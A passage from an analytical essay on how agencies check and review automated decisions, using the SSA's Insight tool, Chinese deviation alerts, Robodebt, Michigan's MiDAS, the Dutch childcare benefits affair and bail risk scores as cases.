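Still, finding more errors with less rework and in less time is what one would expect from a useful tool, so Insight probably had some effect on analysts' work. The study can't establish how large that effect was.

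The office's second study examined two of Insight's flags and found their precision was above 86%, meaning that fewer than 14 in every 100 flags raised were false. That is a good rate for a busy reviewer, but precision does not count the errors that Insight failed to flag. The other checks may be better or worse than these two.

### Hearing decisions and the missing comparison

Checking drafts at the hearing stage could do more good, because a writer can correct a mistake before it affects anyone. In its 2017 plan for reducing its backlog, the SSA predicted that Insight would improve drafts and so reduce remands. The inspector general could not determine whether Insight had done either.

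The agency introduced Insight at five hearing sites in September 2017 and took a year to reach the rest of the country. It could have measured the software's effect by comparing changes in remand rates at the early sites with changes at offices still waiting for it. Instead it counted uses and flags. Between April and August 2018, staff ran Insight 6,636 times, including repeated runs on the same draft. In February 2019 the SSA told the auditors that Insight could not guarantee fewer remands, because many factors determine whether the appeals office sends a case back. Many factors do affect remands, which is why an evaluation needs a comparison group.

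Since the 2011 fiscal year, the appeals office has reviewed randomly selected favourable hearing decisions before the agency pays any benefits. These reviews can reveal errors that Insight missed. With usage records for each draft, the agency could also have compared the review results for decisions written with and without the software.

By the time of the audit, the SSA required decision writers to use Insight on fully favourable decisions and planned to add unfavourable ones later. A flag could help claimants who were about to win, since a badly explained allowance may not survive a later review. But the check was not yet required for claimants whom a judge was about to refuse wrongly.

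The inspector general also surveyed 633 employees with access to Insight. Of the 302 who replied, 274 had used it. The table gives their answers.

| Share of users who said that | Appeals staff (204) | Hearing staff (70) |
|---|---|---|
| The errors Insight described were accurate | 80% | 80% |
| The flags were useful | 76% | 69% |
| Insight made their work faster | 37% | 10% |
| Insight made their work slower | 7% | 23% |

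Hearing staff were more likely to say that Insight slowed their work than that it sped it up. One user explained that Insight gives most of its feedback on a finished draft, so anyone who accepts a flag has to rewrite part of the decision. The 4.7 days saved on appeal may therefore not apply to hearings. Slower drafting may be worthwhile if it prevents a remand, but the agency did not measure Insight's effect on remands.

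Seventy-one users commented that flags were inaccurate or needed improvement, and 49 said that flags did not matter to their review. One user found legal errors in a decision in which Insight flagged nothing. Another received a flag about a claimant's remaining capacity even though the draft followed the appeals office's feedback.

Some of these complaints may stem from a question of authority. Experts in the appeals office had assembled the policy links for the flags, but the SSA's policy office, which is responsible for keeping the rules consistent across the agency, had not reviewed the flags. When staff correct drafts until the flags disappear, whoever writes the checks gains considerable influence over what the rules mean in practice. The inspector general recommended that the policy office review the flags, and that the SSA measure whether Insight was meeting its goals and decide whether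 to make it compulsory for appeals analysts. The agency agreed to all of these recommendations.

### Judges who follow the rules and still disagree

Even a flawless version of Insight would do little to reduce the widest differences in allowance rates between the SSA's judges. A later review by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025), covered the 1,062 judges who each disposed of more than 200 cases in the 2023 fiscal year. On average they allowed 57% of claims, but individual rates ranged from 6% to 95%. In one office, one judge allowed 91% and another allowed 21%. SSA policy is to assign hearing requests to judges in rotation, so differences between claimants are unlikely to explain a gap of that size within an office.

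The inspector general examined the 12 judges with the highest allowance rates and the 12 with the lowest. For most of them, the Appeals Council had agreed with more than 70% of the decisions it reviewed. The inspector general concluded that an extreme allowance rate does not by itself indicate erroneous decisions, and that many factors affect the rate, including how judges interpret evidence and how much medical care claimants can get.

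That conclusion is sound for errors of law and procedure, but weaker for outcomes. The Council asks whether substantial evidence supports the decision and whether the judge made a legal error or abused discretion. When the medical evidence is mixed, either an allowance or a refusal can pass that review. The Council had reviewed only two decisions by some of these judges, and even at an agreement rate of 70%, three in ten decisions have a fault serious enough to justify a remand or reversal.

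Insight has a similar limit, because two judges can read the same file, reach opposite results, and each produce a draft with every required finding and no contradiction. The inspector general's staff interviewed 27 employees, and 12 said that judges interpret the same evidence differently. Software would have to compare judges with one another to find such cases. The SSA has data for that, but it is not supposed to pressure its judges to decide any particular percentage of cases in a particular way. An alert about unusually frequent refusals could amount to such pressure.

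The number of judges who allowed more than 70% of claims nevertheless fell by two-thirds between the 2010 and 2023 fiscal years. Insight can't have caused all of that decline, because the period began seven years before its pilot.

### Insight after the audit

Glaze and colleagues (2022) mention internal SSA studies in which use of Insight was associated with more corrections during drafting and better recognition of problems on appeal. They also say that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and remands have been limited, and that many of its flags rely on fairly simple machine learning.

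The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (April 2025) described Insight as in use at hearings and at the Appeals Council, but took its detailed description from the SSA's 2023 inventory of AI systems. A federal data catalogue entry, *INSIGHT*, updated in March 2025, also describes the software in the present tense. Before the report came out, the SSA told a senator that it trains users to evaluate the output and holds them responsible for its accuracy.

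Insight's status in 2026 is less clear. As of early December 2026, the Social Security Administration's public page on AI, *Super intelligence at Social Security*, did not name it. But the page refers readers to a separate inventory for individual systems, so the omission is not evidence that the agency has retired Insight.

The SSA has other machine checks that select cases for a second look without commenting on the text. The National Academy of Social Insurance lists models for "pre-effectuation review" and "targeted denial review". These models estimate which cases are most likely to contain an eligibility error and refer them for a quality check. The model for targeted denial review can send a denial to a reviewer even if the claimant has not appealed.

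According to TMF's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, the agency intends to improve two systems used for disability determinations more generally: its case-processing system and IMAGEN, which helps examiners find relevant passages in medical records. Examiners consult IMAGEN before they decide, so it is decision support and not a machine check.

### Similar cases and deviation alerts in China

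Chinese courts, unlike the SSA, use systems that warn individual judges when a draft departs from other decisions. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (March 2026), by the public-law scholar Luo, describes these systems using fieldwork and official documents. Luo places them in the "smart court" reforms that began in the 2010s. Courts had to process millions of cases a year, and the Communist Party saw judges' discretion as a political risk. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

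One of the systems requires judges, before ruling, to look up similar past cases that an algorithm selects, and it flags rulings that depart from them. Court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar, which gives them considerable power. For example, a judge who gives a lighter sentence because the thief was destitute will look like an outlier if the software matches thefts only by the amount stolen, but may not if it also matches them by the thief's circumstances.

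A second system issues a deviation alert if the draft judgment diverges from earlier rulings or from administrative guidelines. Unlike earlier rulings, which show what other judges did, a guideline may show only what officials want judges to do. Some platforms also propose a correction. A judge who wants to keep the original draft must first justify the departure to the court's leadership.

The high court of Jiangsu province runs a warning platform of this kind for criminal sentences. As the Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025) explains, the platform collects material from the case file, predicts a sentence, and calculates a "deviance ratio" from the predicted and actual sentences. It issues a warning if the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose the ratio is the difference between the two sentences divided by the predicted sentence, and the threshold is 30%. If the predicted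 sentence is 24 months, an actual sentence of 36 months (a ratio of 50%) would trigger a warning, but one of 30 months (25%) would not.

A fixed threshold on the sentence can flag different cases from Laqueur and Copus's score, which estimates how many judges would have decided the other way. In this example, the platform would let through a 30-month sentence for an offence that nearly always brings 24 months, even though that sentence would be extraordinary. It would also flag many ordinary sentences for an offence where sentences commonly range from 12 to 48 months. To avoid both errors, the threshold would need to vary with how much judges differ on each kind of case.

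Alerts can also alter the data behind later alerts. If judges move their sentences towards the prediction to avoid a warning, the next version of the software will be trained on sentences that the last version influenced. Judges will then appear to agree more, but their decisions will no longer have the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires.

Luo describes a third technology that makes it even less clear whether the judge or the machine is deciding and which is checking. Experimental systems draft whole judgments from templates, and judges in one Jiangsu court called the result "multiple-choice justice". When software both writes the draft and checks it for deviation, the judge is reviewing a machine's decision, so the arrangement is closer to human review than to a machine check.

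### Checks by prosecutors and checks on evidence

Other Chinese systems send their flags to people outside the court or test the evidence before the judge rules. From December 2022 to June 2023, nine prosecutors' offices tried software that looks for possible faults in criminal judgments, the Blavatnik School of Government reports. A flag could give prosecutors grounds to begin "trial supervision", through which they challenge a court's judgment. The judge has already decided by then, and the prosecutors work for a separate institution with an interest in criminal cases. If they follow up only the flags on lenient judgments, they could make sentencing harsher even if the software detects overly lenient and overly harsh judgments equally well.

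Shanghai's 206 System, which the city's high court developed with the technology company iFlytek, checks whether a criminal file contains each required piece of evidence. More than 400 officials from the courts, prosecutors' offices and police advised about 300 company staff on the legal standards to build into the system. According to official media, the system addresses three causes of wrong decisions: weak or illegal evidence, poor examination of evidence, and differences between officials.

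A Shanghai police officer said in 2019 that the 206 System made it impossible for police to fabricate or omit evidence. That is plausible for omitting items on the list but much harder to believe for fabrication, because checking that a confession is in the file can't establish that the confession is true. The system also recommends sentences to judges, which is decision support.

### Official claims, fieldwork and measurements

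The most precise official figures from China are about speed. After the high court of Hainan province adopted AI for drafting, it reportedly produced judgments in less than half the time and drafted procedural documents in up to 90% less time. These figures are for a drafting tool and don't count errors, so they can't show that deviation alerts make judgments more accurate. In April 2025, prosecutors in Anhui province launched a system that detects inconsistencies, among other things. Official reports on it likewise cite thousands of cases and shorter reviews.

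The claim that judges remain in charge is harder to assess. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court in 2022 treats AI as an aid to judges, and the Blavatnik School of Government notes that judges may ignore the sentences several tools recommend. Luo found that judges must explain departures to their superiors and that alerts discourage nuanced reasoning. Both accounts may be right, because they partly concern different software and a judge who is legally free to depart from a recommendation can still have good practical reasons not to.

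Luo also reports that judges start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it, and that appeals become less meaningful because the first judgment already carries an algorithm's authority. Fieldwork is well suited to finding such habits, which official statistics would hardly record. But Luo gives no figures for how many judges do this, how often they change a draft after an alert, or how often the changes are improvements. There is therefore better evidence that pressure to conform exists than of how strong it is, and neither Luo's findings nor the official figures show whether the alerts reduce wrong judgments.

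### What turns a flag into a changed decision

No study compares Insight with the Chinese alerts on the same measure, so any explanation of their different effects has to rest on how the two work. At an SSA hearing, Insight's flag goes to the writer, who can fix a missing finding without changing the judge's conclusion. On appeal, it goes to an analyst who did not write the decision and has no reason to defend it. A Chinese alert concerns the judge's own conclusion, and the judge has to bring in the court's leaders to keep it. Even a wrong alert gives those leaders an occasion to intervene in a case they did not hear.

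Making people respond to flags ensures that they see more errors, but it can also lead them to change correct decisions. In the earlier invented example, software flagged 60 of 100 wrong decisions and also put false flags on 90 right ones. If staff run the software on only 60% of cases, as appeals analysts roughly did with Insight, they will see about 36 of those 60 errors and may dismiss some of them. A compulsory check would show them all 60. But if decision-makers accept every flag, they correct 60 wrong decisions and make 90 right ones wrong, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 130. Requiring a response reduces errors only if people can easily reject false flags. An SSA writer can do so by reading the policy and moving on, whereas a Chinese judge has to persuade a superior.

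Concern about promotion adds to that pressure. Court leaders in China influence judges' appraisals and promotion, so a judge who often defends departures may reasonably fear being seen as difficult. Luo describes algorithms that monitor both rulings and reasoning, which suggests that judges have reason to worry, but does not establish how often alerts have damaged a career. The SSA's judges have more protection. The National Academy of Social Insurance notes that federal personnel law limits the agency's power to review their decisions, and the inspector general describes action against judges for misconduct and complaints, not for unusual allowance rates.

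That protection doesn't extend in the same way to the writers and analysts who see most of Insight's flags. Since April 2018, the SSA has been able to report which hearing employees use the software, and its appeals office sets numerical productivity targets for professional staff. Glaze and colleagues suggest that managers who collect data on how staff work could promise not to use the data in performance evaluations. Without such a promise, a writer might change a sound draft just to clear a flag.

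## How human review of automated decisions works and how it has failed

When software makes the first decision, the agency has to choose which decisions a person will review and when. It can have someone approve every decision before it takes effect, approve only the refusals, check a sample afterwards, or review a decision only when the affected person asks. This choice largely determines how much time a reviewer has for each case and who suffers from uncaught mistakes.

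### Which decisions reach a person

If a person must approve every decision, the software holds each result until a reviewer confirms or changes it. The consulting firm CSG proposed a system of this kind to Michigan's unemployment agency while the agency was planning the fraud software described below. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, CSG suggested that the software recommend a decision and an examiner review it. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would have been easier, as it is for Chinese judges who receive deviation alerts.

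The order in which the reviewer sees the file and the software's result also matters. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports experiments in which people judged more accurately if they made up their minds before seeing mistaken advice from a machine. An agency could hide the software's result until the reviewer has read the file and reached a view, but the reviewer would then be deciding the whole case, and the agency would save little by using the software.

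When only refusals need human approval, the software grants clear cases at once and sends the rest to a person, who can grant or refuse them. "Refusal" here includes any decision against someone, such as a finding that they owe a debt or committed fraud. Nobody checks the grants, so mistakes in people's favour go uncorrected.

With sampling, all decisions take effect, and a reviewer later decides some of them again. This measures errors well but corrects few of them. If 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, a random sample of 500 will contain only about 25 of the errors. To correct the rest, the agency has to work out what the wrong decisions have in common and reopen every case with that feature.

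Review on request happens only if the affected person learns of the decision, suspects that it is wrong and objects in time. But the reviewer often gets information the software didn't have, such as a missing document or the person's own account.

Suppose an agency's software issues 10,000 decisions a month, including 3,000 refusals, and the agency has five reviewers with 700 working hours between them.

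| Form of review | Cases reviewed | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every decision | 10,000 | 4 minutes |
| Approval of refusals only | 3,000 | 14 minutes |
| Random sample of 5% | 500 | 84 minutes |
| Request from one in ten people refused | 300 | 140 minutes |

A reviewer can notice a missing signature in four minutes but cannot read a disability file in that time. An agency's promise that a human will check every decision may therefore mean very little unless the agency also says how long each check takes.

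In all four arrangements, the reviewer can usually change the result in one case but not the rule that produced it. If the software applies a faulty rule to thousands of people, reviewers will keep seeing the same mistake. Software with fixed rules keeps making the mistake until someone with authority collects the corrections and orders a change. Software that learns from corrections can adapt without such an order, but it will also learn the reviewers' mistakes.

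### The case for review only on appeal

In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose using human experts only on appeal, a form of review on request. They model the proposal on the courts. Most of their examples come from medicine, such as deciding who gets a donated kidney, but they intend it for other fields too.

One argument against involving a person in every decision is that it would use scarce experts on decisions most people won't appeal. Another is that it can make the decisions worse, because people are less consistent than algorithms and can be swayed by irrelevant information.

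An invented example shows how this could happen. Software decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers correct half of the wrong decisions they see, but also overturn 4% of the right ones. If they review every case, they correct 250 errors and create 380, so the number of wrong decisions rises to 630. If they review only appeals, and half of the people with wrong decisions and 2% of the people with right ones appeal, they correct 125 errors and create about 8, which leaves 383 wrong decisions. But if only a tenth of the people with wrong decisions appeal, 483 wrong decisions remain, just 17 fewer than without review. The proposal works well only if a good share of the people with wrong decisions appeal, and if they are much more likely to do so than everyone else.

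Cohen and colleagues expect appeals to bring in facts that the software lacks. They borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but the professor has just broken a leg. Such facts are decisive but too rare for a statistical model to include. A kidney allocation model may sensibly consider the distance between donor and recipient, but a reviewer might make an exception for a patient in Hawaii, where every organ has to travel unusually far. Designers can also learn from appeals which facts to add to the model. Appeals give people a say, which may increase trust, and let a reviewer weigh moral considerations that would be hard to program.

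The courts also offer ideas about how closely to review a decision. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer correct only clear errors when the only question is one that software answers better than people do, such as whether a spot on an X-ray needs attention. If the model may be unfair, the reviewer should consider the matter afresh. They also recommend sending similar appeals to one specialist team, because some faults can't be seen in a single case. For example, one hospital algorithm used the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they were. Less had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm directed fewer resources to them. A team with hundreds of patients' files might notice this pattern, which a reviewer with only one file could easily miss.

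It is hard to get the right people to appeal. Cohen and colleagues consider fees, penalties for frivolous appeals and letting reviewers choose which cases to hear as ways to limit the number of appeals. They also consider free assistants, and even payments to those who win, to help people who might otherwise give up. They leave the choice to the designers of each system, who must judge how well people can tell whether they have a good case. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing forms of human review.

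Fees would be a particularly bad choice for a benefit agency, because its claimants often have little money. The medical examples are also more favourable to the proposal than most public benefits. A patient hoping for a kidney will probably find out about a refusal and has a doctor to help challenge it. In Australia and Michigan, many people did not know that a computer had decided anything about them.

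### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which claimed repayments from welfare recipients, replaced a system in which people had investigated each case. The Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings that recipients declared with those that employers reported to the tax office. This produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. The department investigated the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the discrepancy, required employers to provide detailed pay records. The department decided whether the person owed anything only after this investigation.

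The department began piloting Robodebt in 2015 and launched the full online version in September 2016. It expected to handle about 783,000 discrepancies in the 2016–17 financial year, roughly forty times as many as before. It could handle that many because it stopped asking employers for records and left recipients to explain the discrepancies themselves.

Recipients got a letter asking them to check online the income an employer had reported. If a recipient did not reply, or simply confirmed the figure, the software divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and billed the recipient for any difference.

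Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She truthfully declared no earnings while on benefits, and was not overpaid. Her employer reported $26,000 for the year. The software would divide that evenly among 26 fortnights and count $1,000 of undeclared earnings in every fortnight she was on benefits. If she logged on and confirmed that she had earned $26,000, which was correct, she would receive a debt she did not owe.

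The law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. The government's own lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging earnings might not comply with this law, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme, extracted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt's main failure was that the department did not investigate before raising debts. It raised a debt unless the recipient disproved it, which sometimes required five-year-old payslips, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income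 against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

Having a person carry out the same steps would not have helped. From July 2015, before the online system was ready, staff applied the new method by hand, and Glenn reports that they dealt with 100,000 discrepancies this way. But they no longer had to obtain the pay records that could have shown them they were wrong.

People could ask the department to review a debt, but the debt notices did not explain the calculation. Those who did not know that software had averaged their income could hardly object to the averaging. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

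Outside reviewers also missed the main problem at first. Glenn concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. His finding covered the arithmetic but left open whether the department could lawfully presume that people earned their income evenly. The Royal Commission later found that senior officials had given the Ombudsman an untrue explanation of why the 2014 legal advice no longer applied.

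According to Glenn's report, the department raised no debt in about 20% of the cases where the recipient made contact, a similar proportion to that under the old manual process. People with a good explanation were perhaps more likely to respond, so the proportion may have been lower among those who did not, but the software had no way to clear any of them.

A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt without changing the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency set up a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues. It also recommended publishing important first-level decisions on social security. Without such arrangements, each appellant has to find the same fault independently.

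The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on this basis, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). A 2021 settlement led to compensation payments of about $112 million, but lawyers for the recipients challenged it after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026, ten years after the online launch. The judgment summary in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) refers to a "fiasco in public administration". The government will pay another $475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it. An officer could have found the mistake by asking an employer for weekly pay records.

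### MiDAS

Michigan automated an even more serious decision, whether an unemployed person had committed fraud. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decided such cases from October 2013 to August 2015. Carr (2024) explains in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state was short of money after the 2008 recession, and that auditors had criticised its unemployment agency for missing overpayments and failing to collect penalties.

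According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS looked for conflicts between a claimant's record and what employers reported, then automatically sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic messages and 14 if they used paper. If they did not answer, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. If they did answer, certain multiple-choice options also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, which the software could not assess.

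MiDAS then billed claimants for the money, plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, was billed for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. Claimants had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. After that, MiDAS could take their tax refunds, and the agency could take part of their wages.

Review on request failed mainly because people did not know there was anything to review. The agency often posted messages to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, or sent letters to old addresses. It did not follow up on letters that came back undelivered. The questionnaire did not warn claimants that the agency would treat silence as fraud, although CSG had recommended such a warning. Failing to open a message is poor evidence that someone lied about their wages months earlier, though claimants may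 share some of the blame because they had agreed to keep their addresses current and read their messages.

Those who did appeal faced a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to the state audit reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

After a lawsuit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to review its fraud findings. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, which the agency published in 2017, gives separate results for cases that software decided alone and cases that the software referred to an investigator. None of the claimants in these cases had appealed.

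| How the agency made the fraud finding | Cases | Share later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed findings about half as often when an investigator was involved, but the table doesn't show that the investigators caused the difference. The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and they may have received cases with stronger evidence of fraud. Even when an investigator was involved, the agency reversed more than four findings in ten.

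An earlier report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains why the investigators did not do better. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the original decision had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter, the same mistake as in Robodebt. The agency found that Khadija Cole, another of the people who sued, had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014.

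According to the court record, staff who decided fraud cases repeated the software's mistake because they used the same "logic trees", or fixed series of questions, as MiDAS. If the tree treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, an examiner following it reached that result too. The software's makers argued in court that examiners had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases, so the plaintiffs had no complaint about automation. The court replied that this made little difference, because the logic trees compelled the result either way. Human review was nominal because examiners took part but had no independent basis for disagreeing.

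It could also be hard to tell whether a person had taken part in a decision. An agency witness said that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, but the computer log marked the final steps "batch", meaning that MiDAS had performed them. Those steps took place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, the claimant had still been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, so the finding of fraud was wrong. The agency also reversed cases based on quarterly averages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were reluctant to do. Some reversals therefore mean only that nobody could prove fraud.

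The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The later figure of 85% is the better estimate for the computer-only cases because it covers more of them, though Carr gives 93% as the system's error rate for the period. A still earlier check had a similar result. Staff rechecked 7,328 cases that the agency had withdrawn from the hearing queue and upheld 582 (8%) as fraud, according to FOX 17 (2015).

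The agency's review is also a rare test of whether unappealed decisions are correct. Appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases. In the 62,784 cases without an appeal, the agency later reversed about 70% of the findings, or some 44,000. If it had assumed that unappealed findings were correct, it would have missed nearly all of its errors. This is the strongest evidence against relying on appeals alone, though the system gave people unusually poor notice.

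The agency also had a financial reason not to review the automated decisions too closely. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, Michigan Public reports. In its 2017 review, the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a state court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, some of whom had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, according to Carr.

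### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials examined the cases that software picked out, but their review did not prevent serious harm. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros each in childcare benefits, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

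The authority scored applications by how likely they were to contain inaccuracies, using what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality. Officials then scrutinised the highest-scoring applications, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

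Because officials scrutinised the selected files, the model does not fit neatly into either of the two designs, though it was closer to decision support than to an automated decision. But selection could have serious consequences before anyone decided the case. BTW Media describes parents who faced demands for documents and interrupted payments after a score sent their applications for intensive checks. A family that needs the benefit to pay a nursery can't easily wait for the authority to finish those checks.

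A reviewer who receives only high-risk files also has reason to expect something wrong in each one. If the reviewer sees a score but not the reasons for it, they can clear the parent only by finding no fault anywhere in the file, and most people's paperwork has some fault.

An inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives found that the law made that much worse. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024), says that the legislation made recipients responsible for the accuracy of complicated information and erased the distinction between fraud and a mistake. An official who examined a file carefully could therefore find a small but real error and treat an honest parent as a fraudster, so more careful review could do more harm.

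Such a standard can also bias a model that learns from past cases. If officials record forms with trivial mistakes as incorrect, the model will flag more people who make trivial mistakes. They may well be people who read Dutch poorly or work irregular hours rather than people who cheat.

Parents could appeal to the administrative courts, but the inquiry concluded that these courts knew of the policy's devastating results and ignored them. It also found that the legislature had limited people's access to justice, and that money recovered from wrongly paid benefits gave agencies an incentive to look for fraud where there was none. Parents therefore bore the burden both at the first check and on appeal.

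The inquiry blames ministers, parliament, the agencies and the courts, and much of its criticism would apply even if nobody had used an algorithm. But the software affected who came under suspicion. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports that the Dutch data protection authority had already fined the tax office €2.75 million over the affair and called its use of dual nationality illegal and discriminatory. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports that in November 2024 the same regulator found that the Dutch student-finance agency had also used a discriminatory algorithm, to look for misuse of grants for students living away from home. Reviewers can decide every selected case fairly and still leave one group under far more suspicion than another, because nobody examines the files the software did not select.

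### Automating only favourable decisions

An agency can avoid some of these failures by letting software decide only in people's favour. The software approves the clear cases, and a person investigates and decides all the others. If the software wrongly withholds an approval, the applicant waits longer, but the person reviewing the case can still approve it.

Canada's immigration department began using a version of this design in 2018 for online visitor visa applications from China and India, and later extended it to other countries. Its software can find that a routine applicant meets the eligibility requirements, but it can't refuse anyone. An officer still checks for other obstacles, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. Officers also assess eligibility in every application the software did not clear.

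The design may still be unfair to applicants whom the software does not clear. Officers may come to doubt these applications, even though the software may simply have had too little information to clear them. If the department derives the software's rules from past approvals, groups that officers used to refuse will also get fewer quick approvals and wait longer. An agency can test for the first problem by adding unmarked applications that the software would have cleared to the officers' queue. If officers refuse many of these, either the software clears too many applications or the officers have become too suspicious.

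Michigan adopted a similar division of labour for fraud after August 2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency told Michigan Public that trained staff now investigate and decide every fraud case, and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. This restores the step that MiDAS had removed, since staff can ask for evidence instead of working through a logic tree. The state later banned findings of fraud based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Staff can still make mistakes. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41% of all cases, according to the agency, although that figure covers every kind of dispute and people often bring new facts to a hearing.

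When approval is automatic, nobody catches the mistakes in applicants' favour. For a small benefit, an agency may accept this and use sampling to measure how much money it loses. Such mistakes are harder to accept if an approval endangers others or if the benefit is scarce. Cohen and colleagues discuss scarce benefits as "rival goods", of which donated organs are the clearest example. When software allocates a kidney to one patient, it also denies that kidney to everyone else on the list, so no decision is purely favourable. The same is true of places in public housing. An agency therefore has to arrange human review for people who may have waited longer without ever receiving a refusal.

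## How well people correct machines

Robodebt's staff had no pay records to check the averages against, and Michigan's examiners followed the same logic trees as MiDAS. Reviewers with more information and real freedom to disagree might do better. The best evidence on this comes from American bail courts, where judges receive risk scores but often depart from them, and later events reveal some of the mistakes.

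### What risk scores predict and what judges do with them

Most of the risk tools in American courts are simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best known, adds up points for a defendant's age and criminal record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one body, Pennsylvania's parole board, that used more advanced machine learning.

Researchers usually measure such tools by the AUC (area under the curve). An AUC of 0.70 means that, given a random defendant who went on to offend and a random one who did not, the tool gives the first a higher score 70% of the time. Guessing would give 0.50. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The tools' scores are better than guessing but often wrong, so a judge has plenty to correct.

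Judges often depart from the scores, but that doesn't mean they are correcting errors. In one laboratory study, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people who received advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. A pooled analysis of 22 field studies found somewhat less incarceration where courts used risk tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

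A judge may also depart from a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In Virginia, where a tool recommends which offenders to divert from prison, the offender's age, job and marital status helped predict when judges would be more lenient than the tool advised. Race also predicted departures, with longer sentences for Black offenders. Judges may lawfully consider more than risk when sentencing, so later arrests cannot show which of these departures were mistakes. Bail decisions are a better test where judges must by law consider only whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime.

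### Bail judges against their own algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided under such a law in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention if the new-arrest score was 6, and release otherwise. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges or evidence of mental illness. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, so their task was close to human review of an automated decision.

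The outcome differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. Of the defendants it recommended releasing, 12% stayed in jail, while 54% of those it recommended detaining were released.

A simple comparison of arrest rates would not show whether these overrides were wise, because a judge who releases more people will tend to release riskier ones, however well she judges risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores instead. The effect of the judge's discretion is then

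M − A,

where M is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or were rearrested, and A is the share for the algorithm's choice. If the result is positive, the judge's overrides did more harm than good.

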